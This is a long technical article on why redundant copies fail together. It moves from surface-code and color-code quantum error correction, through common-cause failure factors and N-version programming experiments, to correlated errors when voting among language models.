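Google Quantum AI reported the first clear operation of a surface code below the threshold in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024). On Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits, the team ran codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. The largest used 101 qubits: 49 data qubits, 48 measure qubits and four to remove leakage, which occurs when a qubit leaves the two energy levels that represent 0 and 1. Its error rate was 0.143% per cycle, and Λ was 2.14. The logical qubit kept its information for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit.

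Going from distance 3 to distance 7 took nearly six times as many qubits and added about two thirds of a nine. The team extrapolates that reaching an error rate of one in a million would require distance 27 and 1,457 qubits. Halving the physical error rate would lower that logical qubit's error rate by a factor on the order of 10,000, because at distance 27 the logical error rate scales as the 14th power of the physical error rate, and 2¹⁴ is about 16,000.

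The team also tested the relation directly by deliberately adding errors. The curves for the three distances crossed, as they should at a threshold, but below the crossing logical errors fell with an exponent only about 80% as large as predicted. The team tentatively attributed this to correlated errors. Leakage is one source of these, because a leaked qubit can disturb its neighbours for several cycles. On a similar 72-qubit chip, removing leakage in every cycle reduced the share of checks that detected an error by only 12% but raised Λ by 35%.

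A year later, Google lowered the error rate at distance 7 to 0.077% per cycle. In *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025), a learning program adjusted more than a thousand control settings based on the code's error detections. This removed about 20% of the logical errors that remained after experts had tuned the chip by hand. The automated tuning and other improvements, including a newer decoder, cut the rate almost in half at the same distance. With the 2024 components, a similar gain would have required a distance-9 code, which uses about 60 more qubits.

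By October 2026, increasing the code distance had also reduced errors on selected patches of an IBM processor that outside users can access over the internet (*Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory*, 2026). Other machines are still too close to the threshold to benefit clearly from larger codes. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) simulated one such processor and found that larger codes would clearly improve its logical operations only after its physical errors fell, for example by half.

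The best result so far comes from the company Quantinuum, whose Helios computer uses electrically charged atoms as qubits. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured Λ of 12, above the 2021 target. The experiment used the color code, a relative of the surface code that needs somewhat fewer qubits.

| Distance | Qubits on Helios | Errors per cycle | Nines |
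|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 0.00055 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 37 | 0.000038 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 73 | 0.000005 | 5.3 |

*'A new record in quantum error correction'* (Hughes, 2026) reported the last of these rates as a record low. That rate is based on only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. By the relation above, a surface code built from Google's 2024 components would need about 1,060 qubits to match the reported rate. However, Helios's cycles take milliseconds, while Willow's take about a microsecond.

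Part of Quantinuum's gain came from a better method for returning leaked atoms to their proper levels. It reduced logical errors by a factor of 4 at distance 3 and 8 at distance 5. Under the relation, halving the effective physical error rate would produce exactly these reductions, because the exponent is 2 at distance 3 and 3 at distance 5.

How much a code reduces errors also depends on the decoder. On the Helios data, the most accurate decoder gave a Λ of 12, while two faster neural networks gave 7 and 8. Google's decoder had to process a new set of measurements every 1.1 microseconds, and its error rate at distance 5 was 0.35% per cycle, compared with 0.27% for a slower neural network.

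A denser code can also reduce the number of qubits needed, as Hamming's code does for bits. *Mind the gaps* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a distance-12 code that uses 144 data qubits to protect 12 logical qubits. A surface code with the same distance and number of data qubits protects only one.

### Bursts that larger codes cannot correct

The surface-code relation assumes that errors are mostly independent. To find where this assumption fails, Google's researchers used the repetition code, which arranges qubits in a line and corrects only one of the two basic kinds of qubit error. It isn't useful for quantum algorithms, but it reaches large code distances with few qubits, so it reveals rare failures that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones in a small surface code.

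*Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2022) reports about 1.7 errors per million cycles for a distance-25 repetition code. A single high-energy event caused most of these errors, and with the runs around it excluded, the error rate fell further as the distance grew. Such events struck Google's chips of that time about once every ten seconds.

McEwen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Resisting high-energy impact events through gap engineering in superconducting qubit arrays*, explain how one event affects so many qubits. Radiation hits the chip and sends vibrations through it, which break up the paired electrons that carry current in a superconductor. The resulting particles drain energy from a qubit when they cross its junction, a thin barrier inside it. Adding more qubits doesn't help, because the particles appear across the whole chip at once.

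The remedy was to change the components through a method called gap engineering. Thinner aluminium on one side of the junction creates an energy step that most of these particles don't have enough energy to cross. McEwen and colleagues put six qubits with a large step and six with a small one on the same chip, in a checkerboard pattern, and found 154 impacts in 6,000 seconds of measurements. The qubits with the small step lost energy together in each impact, while the qubits with the large step showed no extra errors.

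With this change, Google's 2024 experiment ran a repetition code of distance 29 for 20 billion cycles. At first, errors fell 8.4-fold with each increase of two in distance. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about one in 10 billion cycles. The new aluminium layer had helped to lower this floor by about four nines, which no number of additional qubits could have done. The remaining failures came from six large bursts, which occurred about once an hour and each affected around 30 neighbouring qubits.

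The team didn't know what caused these bursts. Kurilovich, Roberts and colleagues found that the cause was again radiation (*Correlated Error Bursts in a Gap-Engineered Superconducting Qubit Array*, 2025). The particles no longer drain much energy from the qubits, but they shift the qubits' frequencies for about a millisecond, or roughly a thousand cycles. McEwen and colleagues had looked for bursts of energy loss, so their test could not detect bursts of frequency shifts. Kurilovich and colleagues then added pulses that cancel the effects of a frequency shift, which shortened the bursts in the repetition code to about 10 microseconds. The same pulses may not suit other codes.

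Errors correlated in time cause a similar problem. Some operations on logical qubits rely on repeating the same checks over many cycles, so a fault that lasts for several cycles can defeat them. *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (Eickbusch, Noll and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Willow. Errors fell steeply as the checks were repeated for up to about ten cycles, then much more slowly. Occasionally, a qubit heated up to an energy level that the leakage removal didn't cover and disturbed the checks around it for 10 to 15 cycles. The researchers expect that, without a remedy, such errors will outweigh all others at code distances of about 11 to 13.

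They then changed the circuit so that every qubit regularly serves as a measure qubit and gets a full reset. This cut the error rate about a hundredfold at 60 cycles, but made errors about ten times more frequent at 10 cycles, where ordinary independent errors still dominate. In about 320 million runs of 60 cycles, the new circuit failed once, during a radiation burst.

Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations on Helios beyond neighbouring cycles. But their distance-7 code ran for only 580,000 cycles in total, so it was unlikely to catch bursts as rare as Google's, which came about once an hour, or once in about three billion cycles.

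## Testing whether failures are independent

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Common-cause failures limit how reliable voting can make a system, just as radiation bursts limited Google's error-correcting codes. The common-cause share c, which engineers call the beta factor, is the fraction of a component's failures that strike all copies at once.

With three voting copies, shared failures occur at a rate of cq, and each one defeats the vote. Each copy also fails independently at a rate of (1 − c)q, and these failures defeat the vote only when two copies have one on the same use. The trio's error rate is therefore about

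cq + 3((1 − c)q)²

With q = 0.01 and c = 10%, the first term is 0.001 and the second about 0.0002. Their sum is 0.0012, the earlier figure of about one error in 800 uses, compared with 0.0003 if failures were independent. If the components are a hundred times better, with q = 0.0001, the first term is 0.00001 and the second only 0.00000002. Almost every error then comes from a shared cause, and the trio errs more than 300 times as often as it would if failures were independent.

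The table shows the factor by which voting among three copies reduces the error rate.

| Error rate of one copy | No shared failures | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34 | 25 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 330 | 77 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001 | 3,300 | 97 | just under 10 |

The gain from voting is at most 1/c, so voting adds at most one nine if c is 10% and at most two if c is 1%. Shared failures outnumber independent ones once c is greater than about 3q, so the better the components are, the smaller c has to be to prevent this. Above that threshold, the trio's error rate is roughly cq. Cutting each copy's error rate tenfold then adds only one nine to the trio instead of nearly two, and cutting c tenfold adds just as much.

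A cause that strikes only two of the three copies also defeats a majority vote. Stott, Britton and colleagues, in *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, derive a fuller formula for NASA:

3q₁² + 3q₂ + q₃

Here q₁ is the probability that a particular copy fails on its own, q₂ is the probability that a shared cause makes a particular pair fail, and q₃ is the probability that a shared cause makes all three fail. The simpler formula with c leaves out the q₂ term.

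### Shares that engineers have measured

The best data come from US nuclear power plants, where Idaho National Laboratory keeps a database of common-cause failures for the regulator. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists estimates for several periods. In pairs of components, both failed in 4.7% of failure events between 1980 and 1995, and in 1.75% to 4.1% of events in later data. If operators tested both components together, these figures correspond to a c of about 9% for the older data and 3% to 8% for the later data, because each joint event is a failure of two components.

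In groups of three, 1.3% of failure events between 1995 and 2005 involved two components and 0.6% involved all three. With these figures, the formula from Stott and colleagues gives a minimum error rate after voting of about 5.6% of q, so voting could reduce the error rate at most 18-fold. Causes that affect only two copies account for more than two thirds of that minimum.

The share of failures that affect several components depends on the equipment and the cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share is 40% to 70% below the general average for pumps and generators, but two to three times higher than average for strainers, which filter debris out of water. Failures caused by the environment, such as heat or debris, are also far more likely than average to affect several components. Plants recorded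 about 33 common-cause events a year from 1997 to 2001 but only about three a year from 2017 to 2020, so analysts have little recent data.

Data on spacecraft are scarcer still. Hark, Britton and colleagues explain in *Common Cause Failure Modeling* that NASA uses the nuclear figures for launch vehicles because it has nothing more suitable. The article *Typical Common Cause?* cites an estimate of 13% for the Space Shuttle. Stott and colleagues warn against simply carrying the nuclear figures over, because they depend on how operators scheduled their tests and on analysts' judgement about which failures shared a cause.

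A designer without measurements might therefore assume a c between 3% and 13%. Voting then adds at most 1.5 nines if c is 3% and 0.9 nines if c is 13%, however many copies the system has.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, so running three of them gives little protection against bugs. In the 1970s Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a vote among their outputs determines the result. The calculated gain in reliability depends on the assumption that programs written separately fail independently.

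In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any reference books.

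Knight and Leveson accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the 241 output values from each run with those of a well-tested reference program. Any difference counted as a failure. Each input represented an unusual radar event, and they estimated that a million such events could correspond to about twenty years of operation.

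The programs were reliable individually. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs. The average failure rate was 0.07%, which is just over three nines of reliability.

According to a recalculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?*, two or more programs would have failed on about 127 of the same inputs at these rates if their failures had been independent. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such inputs. On two of them, eight of the 27 programs failed.

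Individual pairs of programs show the dependence more clearly. Program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on the same input about twice, but this happened 325 times. Program 7 failed only 71 times, but programs 12 and 14 also failed on all 71 of those inputs, so a vote among these three would have been no better than program 7 alone.

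Contact between students cannot explain the pattern, because all the common faults examined in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One such fault occurred when three points lay on a straight line. The angle is 180 degrees if measured at the middle point and zero if measured at an end point, but more than one student checked only for zero. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first failed whenever the second did.

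Voting still helped. Trios of these programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 18 times less often than single programs. This is a gain of 1.2 nines, compared with about 2.8 if failures had been independent, and corresponds to a common-cause share of about 6%. Reliability varied widely between trios, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) points out that some were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

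### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph argued that a more disciplined process would have given a different result. They called the programming casual and the acceptance tests inadequate. They also considered the problem too small, because its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 pages in an experiment of their own. In that experiment, six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

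Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs had failed far less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments. In one of those experiments, individual programs failed on 27% of the tests, although the tests may have been chosen to be hard. Counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The critics had not published the failure data needed to test independence.

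Joseph also objected that when two programs in a trio fail, the trio gives a wrong result only if their errors are similar, since otherwise there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no output has also failed. Who is right depends on the application. Swedish railway signals, for example, turned red when two programs disagreed, so a disagreement stopped the trains but didn't endanger them.

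The strongest evidence in the reply comes from a NASA study of 20 programs, which Kelly took part in and which used methods close to those the critics recommended. Its results also contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. Single programs failed on 0.6% of inputs and trios on 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement. The critics were right that Knight and Leveson's experiment used small programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they tested.

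### The same experiment with coding agents

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They used Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode with 23 models, and asked each model for one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs. Of the 48, 27 never failed on these inputs, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

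Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, 3.7 times the 115 expected if failures were independent. This ratio understates the dependence, because about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures come from pairing the one very poor program with the others. Among the Pascal programs alone, Ron and colleagues counted 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

Changing the language or the agent system did little to make programs fail on different inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 55% of those written in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 55% of pairs from different agent systems, compared with 65% of pairs from the same system.

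Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. But if the triangle has an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain it, so these programs sometimes reported that the points didn't fit when they did. The mistake is equally easy to make in any programming language.

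Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote for each of the 17,296 possible trios.

| | Single programs | Trios |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting reduced the average failure rate by a factor of three, or half a nine. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, they would have averaged about 0.3 failures per trio. The trios that failed averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419, because two of their programs contained the same mistake.

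Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, one program, which failed on about 1% of inputs, produced more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged only 173 failures each. Another thousand acceptance tests would almost certainly have excluded the worst program. Much of the measured gain was therefore protection against one bad component, which better testing could have provided without tripling the running cost.

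### Why separate work fails together

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published an explanation in 1985, which Littlewood and colleagues set out in their review. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose we pick a program at random from all those that a given development process might produce. The difficulty of input x, written θ(x), is the probability that this program fails on x. The average of θ(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, is the error rate q.

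Suppose that two teams work in perfect isolation. On any particular input x, their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of these squares. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

probability that both fail = q² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams never communicated. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

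Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has only five possible inputs.

| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ | Contribution to q | Contribution to joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.00010 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.00240 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.00221 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.00005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

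A single program fails on 0.58% of uses. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of uses, but they actually fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often. When one fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

In this example, a vote among three programs would have an error rate of 0.63%, higher than that of a single program. More than half of all programs fail on inputs 3 and 4, so the majority is usually wrong on those inputs.

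Both experiments fit this explanation. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". In the coding-agent experiment, the share of failing trios implies that about 37% of the programs made the main circle mistake. At that difficulty, a vote among three programs fails 31% of the time and a vote among nine fails 21% of the time. More copies help because fewer than half the programs fail on these inputs, though the improvement is slow. They would not help against a cause that strikes every copy.

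The Eckhardt–Lee model can rarely be used to predict the reliability of a new system, because measuring θ requires many programs written in the same way. This was too expensive outside experiments when people had to write every program. Language models have made it much cheaper, since a developer can generate dozens of programs, or dozens of answers to one question, and count how many are wrong.

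### Deliberately different methods

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty function. If one program comes from method A and the other from method B, then

probability that both fail = q_A × q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If those inputs tend to be easier for the other method, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

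Suppose that half of all inputs test a program's geometry and the other half its logic. Programs from method A fail on 1.5% of the geometry inputs and 0.5% of the logic inputs, and programs from method B do the reverse, so each program fails on 1% of inputs overall. Two programs from method A both fail on 0.0125% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. A program from method A and one from method B both fail on 0.0075%.

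No one has shown that a real system gets this advantage. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation for the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment, and a negative one only for a contrived case in which researchers had planted errors. Still, in the model, using different methods helps even when the covariance is positive. If two methods are equally reliable but have different difficulty functions, a pair of versions with one from each method fails together less often, on average, than a pair from a single method.

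Using a different method doesn't help if it produces much worse programs. Mixing methods can also make a majority vote less reliable than a single program. In a hypothetical case, three rare kinds of input each make up 0.1% of uses. Programs written with method A always fail on the first and second kinds, those written with method B on the first and third, and those written with method C on the second and third. Each program fails on 0.2% of uses, but a vote among one of each fails on 0.3%, because two of the three programs fail on every one of these inputs.

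Methods with different names can still be prone to the same failures. Changing the programming language, for example, doesn't help someone who has misunderstood the geometry. Knight and Leveson made a similar point about their critics' experiment, in which the 64-page specification prescribed the algorithms and left the six teams little room to differ. Methods are more likely to complement each other if they rely on different information or principles, as when an aircraft has several instruments that measure speed in physically different ways.

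### The test to run

Anyone who has several copies of a component can measure how far their failures overlap.

1. Run every copy on the same inputs, chosen to resemble real use, and record which copies fail on each input. Total failures per copy aren't enough.
2. Compare every output with an answer known to be correct. Some early experiments on N-version programming treated agreement between two programs as proof that both were right, so they could not detect shared mistakes.
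3. For each pair, multiply the two failure rates by each other and by the number of inputs. This gives the expected number of joint failures if the copies are independent. Chance typically moves such a count up or down by about its square root, so an expected count of 127 could easily come out as 116 or 138, but not as 1,255.
4. Divide the number of joint failures by the number of times one copy failed. If the copies are independent, the result is close to the other copy's error rate. If they are equally reliable and it is much higher, it is a rough estimate of c.
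5. Replay the vote on the recorded results. This measures the gain directly, without any assumption about independence.

Individual pairs matter as well as the total, because one poor copy can dominate the expected count, as it did in both experiments. A short test without joint failures is also weak evidence of independence. With q = 0.01 and c = 10%, a thousand inputs produce only about one joint failure on average.

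The same records can be used to test language models that answer the same questions, and their mistakes overlap too. If the count of shared failures is higher than expected for independent failures, the next step is to look for what the copies share.

| What the copies share | How it can make them fail together | A way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Several teams misread or mishandle the same requirement | Have two people write it separately and compare the results |
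| Input data | One faulty sensor misleads every copy | Use sensors that work on different principles |
| Power and surroundings | A power cut, heat or debris reaches every unit | Use separate supplies and locations |
| Maintenance | A technician repeats the same mistake on every unit | Use different staff or different days |
| Prompt | Every call to a model receives the same ambiguous instruction | Reword the prompt independently |
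| Model or software | Every copy has the same gaps and bugs | Use another model or program, and measure the overlap again |

Removing a shared cause of failure can take less work than adding a copy. In the coding-agent experiment, adding one sentence to the specification to explain how to find the smallest circle around three points might have prevented nearly all the joint failures.

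## Voting among language models

A developer can collect votes from language models by sampling one model several times or by asking several different models. Voting across samples from one model removes its random mistakes but keeps the ones it makes consistently. Voting across different models can also remove consistent mistakes, but only those the other models don't share.

### Sampling one model

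Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022, and Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu credit it with popularizing voting among samples from a single model (*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, 2026). As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) concludes that the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

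Suppose a model always gets 60% of questions right, gets another 30% right seven times in ten, and gives the same wrong answer to the last 10% eight times in ten. A single sample is right 83% of the time. A majority vote over enough samples is right on 90% of questions, because it corrects the occasional errors in the middle group. On the last group, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to zero, and adding more samples doesn't help.

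*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured independent and shared error in rough numerical estimates by 15 models. Two samples from the same model varied independently around that model's average for the question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the average errors of different models had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. On these questions, most of the error that repeated sampling could not remove was shared with the other models.

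### Three measures of shared failure

The correlation between two models' errors, r, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. For two models with the same error rate q,

probability that both are wrong = q² + r × q(1 − q)

If two models are each wrong on q = 10% of questions and their errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6% of questions, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, the extra 3.6 percentage points are the variance of the questions' difficulty.

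The effective number of votes converts the average correlation of a panel into a number of independent voters. The average of k independent votes has 1/k of the variance of a single vote. If every pair of voters has correlation r, the average has (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of that variance instead, so the panel carries as much information as this many independent voters:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

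The formula comes from Leslie Kish's work on surveys. However many voters join, the result stays below 1/r.

| Mean correlation r | 3 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

This number does not measure how accurate the voters are, so a panel equivalent to five votes can still do worse than its best member if the other members are much less accurate.

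The all-wrong rate is the fraction of questions that every member of the panel gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a method that selects one of the members' answers cannot have an accuracy above 1 minus this rate, because when every member is wrong there is no right answer to select. Such methods include votes, routers (programs that choose a model for each question) and cascades, which ask a cheap model first and a stronger one if the cheap one seems unsure. A method that writes a new answer from the members' answers could in principle exceed this limit.

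Two imaginary panels show how these measures can disagree. Each has three models answering 100 questions. In panel A, all three models fail on the same 10 questions, and each also fails alone on 10 others. In panel B, exactly two models fail on each of 30 questions, with 10 questions for each pair. Models that fail on the same question always give the same wrong answer.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
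| Questions each model gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Questions each pair gets wrong together | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation r | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Effective number of votes | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Questions all three get wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Questions the majority vote gets wrong | 10 | 30 |

Voting halves the error rate in panel A and raises it by half in panel B, although the correlations between pairs of models are identical. Panel B's vote is less accurate than panel A's even though its models are all wrong at once less often. Pairwise correlations can't determine how often three or more models are all wrong, so a developer has to count those cases directly and measure the vote's accuracy separately.

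### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed more than 350 models, most of them on multiple-choice questions. On a public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

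Even unrelated models would sometimes choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often than others. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they were from different companies. Upgrading every model on a panel may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

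In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 2.6.

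The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single model on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points below the best model. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason in writing lowered it to 1.94. By the same formula, ten people would count as 4 to 5.8 effective votes.

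Many of Kohli's sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose. But the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed.

Chen tested a larger and newer group of models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 330 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics test without answer options, all 67 models failed on 17 problems, an all-wrong rate of 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted a rate of only 2.1% to 2.3%. Its predictions were accurate for two models and became steadily worse as the group grew. Chen attributes the gap to a small set of questions that every model gets wrong, a common-cause failure that pairwise correlations don't reveal.

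With only 17 problems that every model got wrong, the true all-wrong rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. The automatic grader may also have rejected some right answers, which can make a correctly solved problem count as one that every model got wrong. The best model scored only 83.6%, although leading models had scored above 95% on MATH-500 in 2025.

How often every model is wrong also depends on the format of the questions. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with answer options and then without them. At least one model was right on every question when options were given, but without them there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly. When dozens of models choose among a few options, some are likely to be right by luck, so a multiple-choice test makes the all-wrong rate look lower than it would be in open-ended work.

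### A high ceiling and a disappointing vote

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The best model scored 90.5%, but a majority vote among all 15 scored 84.3%.

Manrique and colleagues attribute this to shared errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The models' unequal quality must also have contributed, because each had one vote even though their scores ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, with an average of about 75%. The vote scored much higher than the average model but would have ranked only fifth among the 15.

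A perfect method of selecting answers could add a nine only if the all-wrong rate is at most a tenth of the best model's error rate. None of the following tests met this condition.

| Test | Models | Best single model wrong | All models wrong | Most nines that selection could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 9.5% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| Kohli's sentence pairs | 9 | 28.2% | 5.1% | 0.7 |
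| Chen's MATH-500 problems | 67 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 0.5 |
| Chen's programming problems | 18 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 0.3 |

Real methods gain much less than the last column allows. On the Colombian questions and on Kohli's sentence pairs, voting either produced no measurable gain or lowered accuracy. Kohli also gave more weight to the more accurate models, which raised the panel's score on the sentence pairs from 72.0% to 72.2%. Chen trained several routers on an easier mix of questions, and none was clearly better than always using the best model. The wording of a question gave the routers little information about which model would be right.

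### The error that remains with unlimited voters

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) calculate how much error would remain with infinitely many voters. In their model, a voter errs if the sum of two random quantities exceeds a cutoff. All voters share one quantity, which might represent how misleading the question is, and each voter has its own value of the other. The latent correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the total variance that comes from the shared quantity.

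With infinitely many voters, the individual quantities cancel out. More than half of the voters then err exactly when the shared quantity alone exceeds the cutoff, which happens with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each voter's accuracy, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If ρ is close to 0, the result is close to 0, as it should be for independent voters. If ρ is 1, the result is 1 − p, the error rate of a single voter.

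Li and Hai estimated ρ from 174,384 votes by 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks: checking facts, mathematical solutions, programs and common misconceptions. Among openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6, and 90% of the estimates lay between 0.24 and 0.85. For repeated samples of the same model, the median ρ was 1, and a vote among three samples gained almost nothing.

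| Error rate of one voter | Floor if ρ = 0.24 | Floor if ρ = 0.6 | Floor if ρ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3% | 13.9% | 18.1% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 0.13% | 0.58% |

At the average correlation of 0.6, unlimited voters would add 0.3 nines to a model that has one nine and 0.9 nines to a model that has two. Turkmen and colleagues proved that no way of combining the votes can do better if all the models are equally accurate and equally correlated.

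The formula needs the latent correlation ρ, which is higher than the correlation r between the errors themselves. On MATH-500, r was 0.53 and ρ was 0.78. In an earlier version of the analysis, Chen used r by mistake and predicted an all-wrong rate of 0.16% instead of 2.1%.

For very reliable models, the floor is probably higher than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, with no separate group of questions that every model gets wrong. Such questions act as a common cause of failure. If they account for a share c of the errors, the vote's error rate can't fall below cq, however small ρ is for the other questions.

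### Choosing models that fail differently

Turkmen and colleagues proved that if models failed independently, the best panel of five would be the five most accurate models. Replacing a stronger model with a weaker one can help only when models share errors.

Chen found that diversity helps when the models are about equally good. Among six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, a vote among three different models beat a vote among three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Errors correlated at 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples. On MATH-500, the advantage was 2 points, which could have been chance. But across every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality, the vote scored an average of 2 points below the trio's best member on easier questions and 10 points below on harder ones.

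Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. The two most strongly correlated models in Kohli's panel were Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

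Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to find dissimilar models without graded questions. They collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately. The gain is larger when the answers have a similar structure. After correcting for length and for the characters used, they chose the five-model panels whose members were least alike.

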